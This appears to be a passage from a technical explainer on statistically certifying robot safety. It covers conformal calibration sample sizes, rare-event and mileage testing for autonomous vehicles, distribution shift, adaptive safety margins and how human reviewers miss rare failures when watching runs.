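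In the experiment with 75 calibration decisions, 86% of the splits met the limit, compared with 94% in the experiment with 375. (The paper's summary table gives the 86% for the larger experiment, but its detailed results give it for the smaller one.) The larger experiment also had more decisions for training the predictor and for testing, which could also explain the improvement. If the smaller experiment's test sets also had 75 decisions, the arm would have carried out about 58 of them, and three violations would have broken the 5% limit. A system with a true violation rate of 2.7%, the median in that experiment, would have three or more violations in 58 movements about a fifth of the time. Chance in the test sets could therefore explain why 14% of the splits missed the limit.

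The guarantee itself has a more serious problem. The paper claims that at most 5% of the movements the arm carries out will be violations, but its calibration rule limits violations to 5% of all decisions, including those where the arm does not move. If the arm carries out 78% of decisions, the rule allows violations in 6.4% of its movements. If it carries out only 10%, half of its movements could be violations.

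Singh and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each of the ten tasks, with about 38 calibration decisions per task. For the task that did worst, the share of splits that met the limit rose from 71% to 93%. The arm carried out fewer decisions, 74% instead of 80%. With 38 cases and a 5% limit, their rule allows no executed violations in a task's calibration set, which makes the thresholds strict.

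### Ways to need fewer runs

Cross-validation helps when engineers have to train and calibrate a model on the same small set of scenes. With 60 dangerous scenes, they could train a danger predictor on 30 and calibrate it on the other 30. With cross-validation, they could instead train several predictors, each leaving out a different part of the data, and score each scene with a predictor that was not trained on it. This gives 60 calibration scores instead of 30. If they trained the predictor on other data, they can use all 60 scenes for calibration without cross-validation.

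Reusing training scenes for calibration gives a weaker guarantee than using separate scenes. The jackknife+, which reuses data this way, in general guarantees only that the average miss rate is at most 2α. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) explains that a guarantee for the particular data set also requires a stable predictor, meaning one whose output hardly changes when a scene is removed from training. Large neural networks may not meet this condition when the training set is small. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) usefully reports the benefit of reusing training data as the number of separate calibration cases that would have produced the same spread in results.

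A 0.1% limit requires 2,995 crossings without a failure. Engineers can run these overnight in simulation, but the certificate then applies only to the simulator. To extend it to the real robot without trusting the simulator, they would have to repeat some of the scenes in reality and count how often the real robot fails where the simulated one succeeded. The real risk is at most the simulated risk plus the rate of these mismatches. After 59 real runs without a mismatch, that rate could still be 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995 real runs without a mismatch, as many as testing the real robot directly.

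A simulator reduces the number of real runs needed more when failures are common. Farzaneh and Simeone cover prediction-powered inference, in which engineers estimate the risk from many predicted outcomes and use a few real ones to correct the bias. Suppose the real robot fails at 20% of attempts to open a door, and the simulator predicts the right outcome 95% of the time. The engineers only need to measure the difference between the real and simulated outcomes. Its variance is at most 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the real outcomes, so they need about a third as many real runs for the same precision.

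When failures are rare, engineers can make them more frequent in the test and then correct the estimate for this. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the robot's path in one crossing in 1,000, the robot collides in 10% of these crossings, and it never collides otherwise. Its overall risk is 0.01% per crossing. If the engineers simulate 200 crossings with a running pedestrian and see 20 collisions, they can multiply 10% by 1/1,000 to get 0.01%, with a standard error of about a fifth of the estimate. They would need about 222,000 randomly chosen crossings to get the same precision.

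This method, importance sampling, depends on knowing how often pedestrians run out. If they do so once in 200 crossings rather than the assumed once in 1,000, the true risk is five times the estimate. The engineers must also avoid simulating other causes of collisions too rarely. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that a badly chosen test distribution can make the estimate less precise than ordinary sampling would. If the engineers simulate cyclists at a hundredth of their normal frequency, for example, each collision with a cyclist has to count a hundred times, so the estimate depends on whether one happens to occur.

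Scher and colleagues estimate the total probability of failure by changing the random disturbances, such as sensor noise, to move from one failing run to similar ones. Engineers don't have to guess in advance where the failures are, and they can also use the method to adjust the controller so that failures become rarer. The method works even if engineers can only observe the robot's output, but they have to know the probability distribution of the disturbances, which must not depend on what the robot is doing. They can measure sensor noise well enough for this, but they know much less about how often pedestrians look at their phones while stepping off a kerb.

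### Miles needed on the road

For fatal crashes, the engineers can count miles driven instead of runs. If fatal crashes occur at a rate r per mile, a fleet drives M miles without one with probability e^(−rM). This probability falls to 5% when M is about 3/r. At Liu and Feng's figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers, the fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than they are. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take five and a half years to cover that distance.

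A fleet could be much safer than human drivers and still fail this test. If its true rate were half the human rate, it would get through 300 million miles without a fatal crash only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, it would have to drive about 1.9 billion miles, and it could have up to 12 fatal crashes over that distance and still pass. The company would also have to keep the cars' software much the same throughout, or assume that updates did not make it worse.

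Robotaxi companies can reach conclusions about milder crashes far sooner than about fatal ones. If human drivers have a type of crash once per million miles, three million miles without one are enough to bring the upper limit on the fleet's rate down to the human rate. But a fleet that avoids minor collisions may not avoid fatal ones to the same degree, since the causes can differ. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, the exact upper limit on the fatal crash rate is still three times the human rate.

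### What tens or hundreds of cases can support

A limit that sounds low for a single run can be far too high for daily use. A delivery robot that makes 100 crossings a day and collides in 5% of them has five collisions a day. To certify that it has at most one collision a year, engineers would need about 109,000 crossings without a collision, so a calibration set of the usual size is far too small to support that claim on its own.

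With 20 to 50 dangerous scenes, engineers can set an alarm threshold by a method that keeps the miss rate to at most 5% on average across calibration sets, but they cannot be confident that their own threshold meets that limit. Twenty complete runs are enough to reject a very bad setting, but even if none of them fails, they rule out only risks above 14%. With a few hundred runs, engineers can certify a risk limit of 1% to 5% for a good setting, compare a short list of candidates, or set separate thresholds for several kinds of weather.

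Small calibration sets can help support a claim about rare accidents if the engineers use them for the step where failures are relatively common. With 59 dangerous scenes and the highest score among them as the threshold, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the alarm misses at most 5% of dangerous scenes. If a dangerous scene arises once in 1,000 crossings, the alarm then misses one at most once in 20,000 crossings, or about once every 200 days. The engineers can estimate how often dangerous scenes arise from ordinary recordings, without waiting for collisions. They still have to check that the robot stops in time after a warning, and that the 59 scenes resemble the dangerous ones it will meet.

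## When the guarantee fails in deployment

Fifty-nine dangerous scenes can support a 5% limit on missed warnings only if they are independent of one another and resemble the scenes the robot will encounter. Engineers often violate the first condition by cutting many scenes from a few recordings. The second can fail because people change their behavior when the robot's behavior changes, or because the robot works in conditions that nobody recorded.

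### Ten thousand frames from twenty drives

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers record 20 drives and take 500 camera frames from each. They have 10,000 frames, but the frames of one drive are too alike to count as separate cases. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of each household. They estimate how many independent cases such a sample is worth as

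n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of frames, m the number per drive, and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same drive. With m = 500 and ρ = 0.3, the 10,000 frames are worth 10,000/150.7, or about 66 independent cases.

More frames from the same 20 drives would add almost nothing, because with this correlation they can never be equivalent to more than 20/0.3 ≈ 67 independent cases. If the same total of 10,000 frames came from 40 drives, with 250 frames from each, it would be equivalent to 132 independent cases.

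The formula is only a rule of thumb. It describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, and it assumes all pairs of frames from one drive are equally correlated, although frames a second apart are much more alike than frames ten minutes apart. The engineers also can't set n = 66 in the conformal procedure and claim its guarantee, because the guarantee is proved only for exchangeable cases.

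A team with 20 drives can get a guarantee by treating each drive as one case. If they pick one dangerous scene at random from each drive, much as Luo and colleagues took one path from each scene, the threshold limits the chance of missing a randomly picked dangerous scene in a new drive. If they use the highest score from each drive instead, the threshold limits the chance of any miss in a new drive. Either method gives 20 scores, just enough for a finite threshold at a 5% limit.

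Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, used the start of a run as their unit. They measured how much a simulated robot arm's commands change when its fixed camera slips by up to one degree and one millimetre along each axis. For each of 200 calibration starts, they drew one camera position at random, compared the commands with and without the slip at 16 recorded moments, and kept the largest difference as the score. At a 1% limit the rank is ⌈201 × 0.99⌉ = 199, so their bound was the second-highest score. Treating each moment as a separate case would have given them 3,200 cases but no guarantee for a whole run.

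In a test on 100 other starts, 99% to 100% stayed within the bounds. This agrees with the 99% claim but hardly confirms it. If new starts exceeded a bound 3% of the time, three times the rate the claim allows, 100 tests would still show at most one failure 19% of the time. At 95% confidence, 100 tests with no failures rule out only failure rates above 3%, and 100 tests with one failure rule out only rates above 4.7%. The 99% figure therefore depends much more on the proof and its assumptions than on the tests.

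The 16 moments came from runs of two fixed reference models, so every model Huang and colleagues compared faced the same moments. This makes the comparison fair, but an arm acting on its own altered commands may soon reach positions absent from the reference runs.

### When the robot changes how people walk

A robot among pedestrians also changes how they behave. Suppose engineers calibrate a safety radius, the extra distance that allows for errors in a pedestrian's predicted path, while the robot keeps far away from people. Pedestrians ignore the robot and walk straight on, so the prediction errors are small and the engineers choose a small radius. The robot then passes close to people, who stop or step aside, and the errors exceed the radius. If the engineers recalibrate, they get a larger radius, the robot keeps its distance again, and the new data no longer match how pedestrians behave.

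As an invented example, suppose that when the robot plans with a radius of 2 m, 95% of pedestrians stay within 0.5 m of their predicted paths. When it plans with a radius of 0.5 m, it disturbs people so much that 95% of them stay only within 0.9 m. Between these values, the radius needed to contain 95% of pedestrians rises steadily, by about 0.27 m for each metre that the engineers take off the planned radius.

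Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proposed a way out of this circle that proceeds in rounds.

1. The engineers start with a radius r₀ so large that it is safe however people react.
2. They run the robot's plan n times and record the pedestrians' paths.
3. They rank the prediction errors and compute the radius q that would have been right for this plan. They use a slightly stricter rank than usual to get a calibration-conditional guarantee.
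4. They add an allowance for how much people may change their behaviour when the plan changes.
5. They make a new plan with the resulting radius and go back to the second step.

The allowance comes from a sensitivity bound, written β, which limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's controls. If the largest change in any control between the old plan and the new one is d, no pedestrian's path shifts by more than βd, so a radius of q + βd is large enough for the new plan. But d depends on the new plan, and the new plan depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues either search for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition or use a second bound, on how much the plan changes with the radius. Multiplying the two bounds gives κ, the most that the radius needed can change for each metre of change in the planned radius. When people stayed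 closer to their predicted paths than the old radius allowed for, the new radius must satisfy

r_new = q + κ(r_old − r_new), and therefore r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ).

When people strayed further than the old radius allowed, the rule for the new radius becomes r_new = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ), which is larger than q.

In the invented example, κ must be at least 0.27. With κ = 0.3, the second radius is (0.5 + 0.3 × 2)/1.3 = 0.85 m. The table compares this rule with simple recalibration, which uses the last measured radius unchanged. The table leaves out sampling error.

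| Round | Radius used after simple recalibration | Radius needed | Radius used with the allowance | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.90 m | 0.85 m | 0.81 m |
| 2 | 0.90 m | 0.79 m | 0.82 m | 0.82 m |
| 3 | 0.79 m | 0.82 m | 0.82 m | 0.82 m |

Both rules end up near the same radius, but simple recalibration uses a radius that is far too small in the first round. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* also alternates between planning and recalibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that this method's guarantee applies only after the process settles, which may never happen.

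### What the iterative method assumes and what it achieved

The guarantee depends on people reacting smoothly, so that a small change in the robot's plan causes only a small change in their paths. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not react this way. If the robot brakes half a second earlier, the pedestrian may walk instead of waiting, and soon be metres from where they would otherwise have been. The formula for κ also requires the plan to change smoothly with the radius, and a planner that switches from passing on the left to passing on the right violates this.

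Even when people react smoothly, engineers have to know how strongly they react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β from limits on how strongly each moment affects the next, but this value grows so fast with the length of the plan that it can soon become too conservative to use. They suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, which adds another chance of error to δ. A first radius that is safe for any reaction may also leave the robot without a permitted route, and then it cannot collect the data for the next round.

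Each round also needs fresh runs. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the method's rank formula requires at least 150 runs per round because it uses the simple form of Hoeffding's bound. An exact binomial calculation would require only 29. The 5% error probability applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds, one of the radii may well be too small.

The first experiment simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately used a prediction model that ignores this reaction. They ran each plan 1,000 times, aiming to keep 90% of pedestrian paths within the radius. With their method, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 distance units, and the share of paths within it stayed at or above the target. With simple recalibration, almost no paths stayed within the radius in the early rounds, though the share recovered later. Two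 methods that calibrated only once kept a radius of about 0.54, and almost no paths stayed within it. Many of the paths that left the radius may not have led to a collision, because this pedestrian moves away from the car.

In the second experiment, one drone flew among five others, with 200 runs per round. The first measured radius was 1.31 m, but the method allowed only a cautious step from 8 m to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth round, the radius was about 1 m and the drone made much better progress towards its goal. The radius settled in this experiment, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will, because the proof requires κ below 1/3 and the experiment used 0.6.

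This experiment provides little evidence about safety, because no drone collided under any of the four methods compared. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour when the first drone's plan changed. The researchers could also repeat an encounter hundreds of times in both experiments. But a delivery robot meets a particular group of pedestrians at a particular corner only once, so its engineers would have to pool different encounters or trust a simulator's model of how people react.

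### When the world changes

Weather, roadworks and school holidays change the scenes without any involvement of the robot. For a fixed setting, the total variation distance limits how much harm this can do. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. A collision is an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than this distance:

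risk in deployment ≤ risk in calibration + total variation distance.

If a setting has a risk of 5% on the calibration distribution, and the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is 0.1, its risk in deployment can be as high as 15%. This happens if icy slopes on which the robot always collides replace a tenth of the scenes, all of which it would have handled without a collision. The same limit holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

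A distance of 0.1 can triple the risk, yet it is hard to notice. Even an observer who knows both distributions perfectly, and sees one scene that is equally likely to come from either, can guess its origin correctly at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The bound is often useless when conditions change obviously. Anyone can tell a snowy scene from a summer one, so the distance between the two distributions of scenes is 1 and the bound on the risk is 100%, even if the robot brakes almost as well on cleared pavements. The engineers can get a tighter bound by comparing the distributions of scores or losses instead of whole scenes, but they need data from the new conditions.

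### Calibrating for a change in advance

If the engineers know a limit on the distance, they can allow for it when they set the threshold. To keep misses at or below 5% when the distance may be up to 0.03, they calibrate for 2%, which requires at least 49 dangerous scenes instead of 19. If the distance may be 0.05 or more, only an alarm that is always on has the guarantee.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible form of this robust calibration. It allows every score to shift by up to ε, and a share ρ of the cases to change in any way. With 1,000 recorded prediction errors and a 10% limit, the ordinary safety radius is the 901st-smallest error. With ρ = 3% and ε = 0.2 m, the engineers instead take the 932nd-smallest error and add 0.2 m. This method suits a change that makes all predictions slightly worse and a few much worse. The engineers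 must choose ε and ρ beforehand, and they cannot determine from the calibration data alone how different the new conditions will be.

Reweighting requires more specific knowledge but can be less wasteful. Suppose 10 of 100 dangerous scenes in a calibration set took place at night, and the engineers know that 40% will in winter. They give each night scene a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each day scene a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, then set the threshold by total weight instead of by the number of scores. At a 5% limit, four of the 100 scores may lie above the threshold if they are unweighted. After weighting, one night score above the threshold counts as much toward the limit as six day scores.

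Weighting the calibration scenes assumes that only the mix of scenes changes, and that night scenes in winter are like night scenes in summer. Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. The 100 scenes now provide about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones, by a common rule of thumb that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Weighting cannot make up for conditions that are missing from the calibration set, such as snow in a set collected in summer.

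### Synthetic calibration data

Rahaman and colleagues fill such gaps with generated data. They assume that a quantity the robot can measure, such as traffic density or visibility, describes how conditions have changed. They train a diffusion model to generate prediction errors for any value of this quantity. The model generates the errors directly because generating whole pedestrian paths would take too long. During operation, the robot measures the current value, generates several hundred errors to match it, and calibrates its safety regions on them.

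The generated errors are only as accurate as the diffusion model, so they also use robust calibration to allow for the difference between generated and real errors. They estimate this difference from a few real cases in the new conditions, or bound it using the model's performance on held-out data. For conditions with no data, they use data from the most similar known conditions. They acknowledge that nobody can determine the size of the difference without prior knowledge, and that engineers could treat it as a setting to adjust by experiment. The difference would then be another safety parameter, and the guarantee would depend on how well engineers chose its value.

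One test of the method used a simulated two-lane corridor where a car had to avoid two moving obstacles. The obstacles steered towards increasingly different goals across ten environments, five of which were used to train the diffusion model and five kept for testing. The test measured the obstacles' average sideways speed. Four of the five unseen environments lay between two training environments, so the results are better evidence of how the method performs within the known range of conditions than outside it.

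With robust calibration on generated data, the obstacles stayed within their predicted regions at least as often as the 90% target required in all ten environments, and the car had almost no collisions. With a fixed calibration set from the original environment, the car collided frequently when it followed a plan made at the start. Generated data without the robust correction also led to some collisions. When the car replanned at every step, it had fewer collisions, even where the obstacles left their regions more often than the target allowed. Engineers who count only collisions might therefore not notice that the calibration has failed until the car meets a situation that leaves no time to replan.

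Planning could be too slow for deployment. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, each planning step took up to half a second, while the simulated car moves in steps of an eighth of a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the car would have to reuse its regions for several steps or generate them faster. They also leave for future work how the car's own actions change the obstacles' behaviour, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address.

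### Adjusting the margin while the robot works

Engineers who cannot predict how conditions will change can let the robot adjust its own margin. *Conformal Decision Theory* gives a simple rule for this. For a margin that makes the robot more cautious as it grows, the rule is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the loss at step t and the step size η determines how fast the margin changes. Suppose the delivery robot's loss is 1 if it comes within half a metre of someone during a crossing, and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and η = 0.1 m, each violation widens the margin by 9.5 cm and each crossing without one narrows it by 0.5 cm. The margin therefore stays level when there is one violation in every 20 crossings.

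The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After T crossings,

average loss = α + (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηT).

The average can stay well above α only if the margin keeps growing. It stops growing if there is some margin λ_safe that is wide enough to keep the average loss at or below α whenever the robot uses at least that margin for K crossings in a row. The average loss after T crossings is then at most

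α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/T.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even if an opponent chooses how the pedestrians move, and it requires neither a calibration set nor exchangeability. But it requires that a safe margin exists. That is a strong assumption for a robot among people, because someone can walk into the robot even when it has stopped.

Suppose the robot starts with a margin of 1 m, a margin of 2 m is safe, and K = 10. The bound is 25% after 100 crossings, 7% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. It therefore allows 25 violations in the first 100 crossings, all of which could happen in the first week. If the loss recorded collisions instead of close passes, the robot could kill someone on its first crossing, and the average loss would fall to 0.1% after 999 more crossings without a collision.

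The rule also needs violations to work. If the robot starts with a margin of 2 m and has no violations, it narrows the margin to 1 m within 200 crossings and keeps narrowing it until violations occur. The rule is therefore better suited to mild, frequent losses than to rare accidents. One compromise is to let the rule make the robot more cautious than a certified setting but never less. This gives up some speed, and it protects people only if the extra caution does not create new dangers.

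### One drone video and a conveyor belt

The main robot experiment in *Conformal Decision Theory* replayed a drone video of a busy pedestrian area while a simulated robot crossed it, so the pedestrians could not react to the robot. λ was the weight that the planner gave to staying away from predicted pedestrians, and the aim was an average distance of at least 2 m to the nearest person. The experiment compared this with a method that adjusts the size of prediction regions around pedestrians and then avoids those regions. The table shows the comparison method at one of its three step sizes, but the robot had a collision at all three.

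| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Average distance to nearest person | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on avoiding people | – | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adjusted prediction regions | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 4.6 m | 0.80 m | Yes |
| Adjusted weight | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusted weight | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Adjusted weight | 500 | 17.3 s | 4.0 m | 1.12 m | No |
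| Adjusted weight | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Large fixed weight | – | Never | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

Adjusting the weight directly got the robot to its goal faster than adjusting the regions, because the robot could ignore prediction errors about people who were not in its way. With adjusted regions, an error about a distant pedestrian could enlarge all the regions until no route remained. The robot then stood still, and people sometimes collided with it.

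Every planner in the table met the 2 m target on average, including the one that ignored people and came within 16 cm of someone. Meeting the guarantee therefore did not distinguish the safe planners from the unsafe ones. Among the adjusted planners, safety depended on the step size, because the weight had to rise quickly enough when the robot came near people. The bound on the average does not show how to choose a step size that achieves this, and a single video is too little evidence to choose one by experiment.

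The rule worked better on a simulated conveyor belt, where it adjusted the speed to keep a robot's failed grasps to at most 5% of the items. Over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within the limit, and the robot grasped about as many items as it would have at the best fixed speed that meets the limit. Two standard learning algorithms exceeded the limit. An average over time is the right measure here because a single failed grasp does little harm and the operator cares about the total. The belt also has an obvious safe setting, since it causes hardly any failed grasps when it barely moves.

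### Five per cent overall and forty per cent at night

An average can also hide differences between situations, as it did for the robot that collided only in fog. Suppose the delivery robot meets 1,000 dangerous scenes, 100 at night and 900 during the day. Its alarm misses 40 of the night scenes and 10 of the day scenes.

| Time of day | Dangerous scenes | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
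| Night | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The alarm's average miss rate is within the 5% limit, but the rate is 40% for someone walking home in the dark. A calibration-conditional guarantee has the same problem, because it still averages over the situations in which the robot works.

The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of situations. If 40% of dangerous scenes occur at night in winter, the same alarm misses 16.7% of them, even though its miss rates by day and by night have not changed. The engineers could reweight the calibration set to bring the winter average back to 5%, but the alarm could still miss 12.5% of dangerous scenes at night if it missed none by day.

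A hidden group can also consist of individual robots. Huang and colleagues drew a new camera position for every start, so their 1% limit is an average over camera positions. A real camera that slips usually stays where it is, so the robot then makes all its runs with the same error. If one robot in 50 exceeded the bound on half its runs because its camera had slipped, and the other 49 never exceeded it, the fleet would still meet the 1% limit. To make a claim about each robot, the engineers would have to measure how far its camera had slipped and calibrate for slips of that size.

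For the alarm, the engineers can calibrate a separate threshold on night scenes, or keep the robot indoors after dark until they have enough night scenes for that. Once the robot is working, they can also record the conditions of every dangerous scene and check whether the alarm misses more often in some conditions than in others. An alarm with a 5% miss rate would miss two or more of five night scenes only 2% of the time, while one with a 40% miss rate would do so 66% of the time. The engineers should decide which groups to compare before they look at the records. If they compared 50 separate groups of five scenes each, there would be a 68% chance of two or more misses in at least one group, even if the true miss rate were 5% in all of them.

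## Choosing settings by watching generated behaviour

The methods described so far need a written rule that scores each run. Engineers often choose a setting by visual inspection instead. They watch some runs, or plot the robot's paths, and keep the value that looks best. Rempe and colleagues balanced the objectives of their scenario generator this way. Visual inspection is a good way to find out what is wrong with a setting, but it provides little evidence that a setting is safe.

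### What watching can find

A written rule covers only the problems that its author thought of. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), an earlier paper on the STAC monitor that Agia describes, counts a run as a success if the robot completes its task in time. In one simulated task, the robot has to close a box, and a run can count as a success even if the robot damages the lids. Anyone watching would see the damage. They would also see at once if a delivery robot had a perfect safety record only because it never left its parking space.

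People are also good at recognising unnatural motion. A robot arm may complete its task but jitter constantly, which wears out its joints and alarms people nearby. Few engineers have a rule for how much jitter is too much, and watching the arm for a minute is quicker than writing one.

Watching generated behaviour can also show why a robot fails. Rempe and colleagues sorted their generated collisions into ten groups by the position and heading of the other car, then inspected and named each group, using labels such as "head on" and "behind". In most of the collisions in these two groups, the planner crashed at every setting they tried, because it could not change lanes. The collision rate alone would not have shown this limitation, and no setting could have fixed it.

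Inspection is also quick. Twenty runs of 30 seconds take ten minutes to watch, and a single bad run can be enough to reject a setting. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers want a collision risk below 0.1% per run. A robot that met this limit would have at most a 2% chance of a collision in 20 runs, so one collision is strong evidence against the setting. The engineers can also have a program sort 1,000 simulated runs by how close the robot came to a pedestrian, and watch the 20 closest. This finds problems faster than watching randomly chosen runs, although the share of bad runs among those 20 will be much higher than in normal use.

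### Twenty runs without a failure

A small number of runs provides much weaker evidence when none of them fails. If a setting fails in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 runs is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The engineers would have to watch 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 30 seconds per run, that takes about 75 minutes for one setting and more than six hours for five.

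Comparing settings by eye is also unreliable. Suppose one setting fails in 2% of runs and another in 10%. If the engineers watch 20 independent runs of each, they have a 23% chance of seeing no more failures with the second setting than with the first.

These calculations depend on the engineers picking the runs at random. In practice, they may watch the first few scenes in a data set, or runs at a familiar crossing where they have tested the robot for months, and twenty runs at one crossing may reveal little about how the robot behaves at others.

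### Failures that the watcher misses

The calculations also assume that the watcher notices every failure. If a setting fails in a share α of runs and the watcher notices a share s of the failures, each run looks like a failure with probability sα. The chance that n independent runs all look clean is (1 − sα)ⁿ. To certify a risk limit of α with error probability δ, the engineers therefore need

(1 − sα)ⁿ ≤ δ, and so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − sα).

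With α and δ both at 5%, a watcher who notices every failure needs 59 runs with no noticed failure, as before, and one who notices 70% of failures needs 85. If the watcher never notices a certain kind of failure, no number of runs can rule it out.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, measured how often people miss hazards in driving videos. They showed licensed drivers clips from dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long, and asked after each one whether it contained a hazard that required an immediate response. The hazards included pedestrians, animals and braking cars. Most of the experiments had sixteen participants, who each judged one series of clips in which hazards were common and another in which they were rare. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to the measured miss rates.

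| Clips with a hazard | Told after each clip whether the answer was right | Hazards missed | Clean runs needed for a 5% limit | Clean runs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 18.2% | 72 | 365 |
| 4% | Yes | 39.7% | 98 | 496 |
| 4% | No | 26.6% | 81 | 407 |
| 1% | Yes | 56.9% | 138 | 694 |

Drivers who received feedback missed hazards more than twice as often when only 4% of the clips contained one as when half the clips did. Their ability to tell hazardous clips from safe ones did not measurably change, but they became less willing to report a hazard, and their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The figure for a 1% hazard rate is less precise because each of the 32 drivers in that experiment saw only five hazards at that rate. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of these drivers that people tend to miss rare hazards, but the warning made no significant difference.

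Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported it in a task that resembles the screening of luggage and medical images. The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a baggage-screening game described in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science), players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a person who reliably spots a robot's common mistakes, such as clipping a kerb, may overlook a kind that occurs once in a thousand runs.

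Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether people miss even highly dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. They combined the results of Kosovicheva and colleagues with danger ratings of the same clips from 48 other drivers. People missed fewer of the more dangerous hazards overall. But in the main experiment, where they received feedback, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

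### How far these results apply to robot runs

Engineers watching a robot have some advantages over the drivers in these experiments. They know the robot, and they can replay a run, slow it down and view it from another angle. This should reduce their misses, but probably not to zero. Radiologists can also study an image for as long as they like, but they still miss some cancers. According to the trade article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that experts reading mammograms missed 30% of the cancers in their normal clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancers were common.

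Expertise does not seem to remove the effect of rarity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which radiologists and airport security officers behaved much like novices.

Feedback matters here because engineers who judge runs by eye usually have nobody to tell them whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who are repeatedly told "nothing there" was correct learn that targets are rare and become more reluctant to report one. Without feedback, the drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that Kosovicheva and colleagues did not find significant. Song and Wolfe found a small but significant effect in the same data after accounting for the danger ratings. Rarity may therefore matter less for an engineer without feedback than the 39.7% in the table suggests,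 but the drivers still missed about a quarter of all hazards.

Full robot runs are also much longer than a third of a second, so the watcher has to stay alert until something happens. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. An engineer who watches 140 uneventful crossings in an afternoon is probably at similar risk.

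None of these experiments measures s for people watching a robot. A value of 0.7 is a reasonable guess for hazards as varied as those in the driving clips, but s could be close to 1 for obvious collisions and close to 0 for a gripper that presses slightly too hard.

The engineers can estimate s by mixing recordings of known failures into the runs they watch. If a watcher notices 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70%, but with 95% confidence they can say only that s is above 49%. To be cautious, they would use 0.49 in the formula, which raises the number of clean runs needed for a 5% limit to 121. The certificate could then be wrong in two ways, each with a probability of at most 5%, so its total error probability could be as high as 10%.

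Known failures may also help the watcher find others. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Students found more Ts in those trials when the researchers added 50 trials with a known target and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained the same kind. Recordings of a robot clipping a kerb would therefore probably not help a watcher notice a robot that rolls backwards into someone.

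Other remedies have mostly not worked. Becker and colleagues list attempts to make people wait before answering, record them on video, or show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, none of which removed the effect. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. In theory, if two watchers each notice 70% of failures and their misses are independent, they would together notice 91% and need only 65 clean runs. They would gain less if both tended to miss the same subtle failures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies helped in an earlier series of experiments. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

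### A tendency to approve

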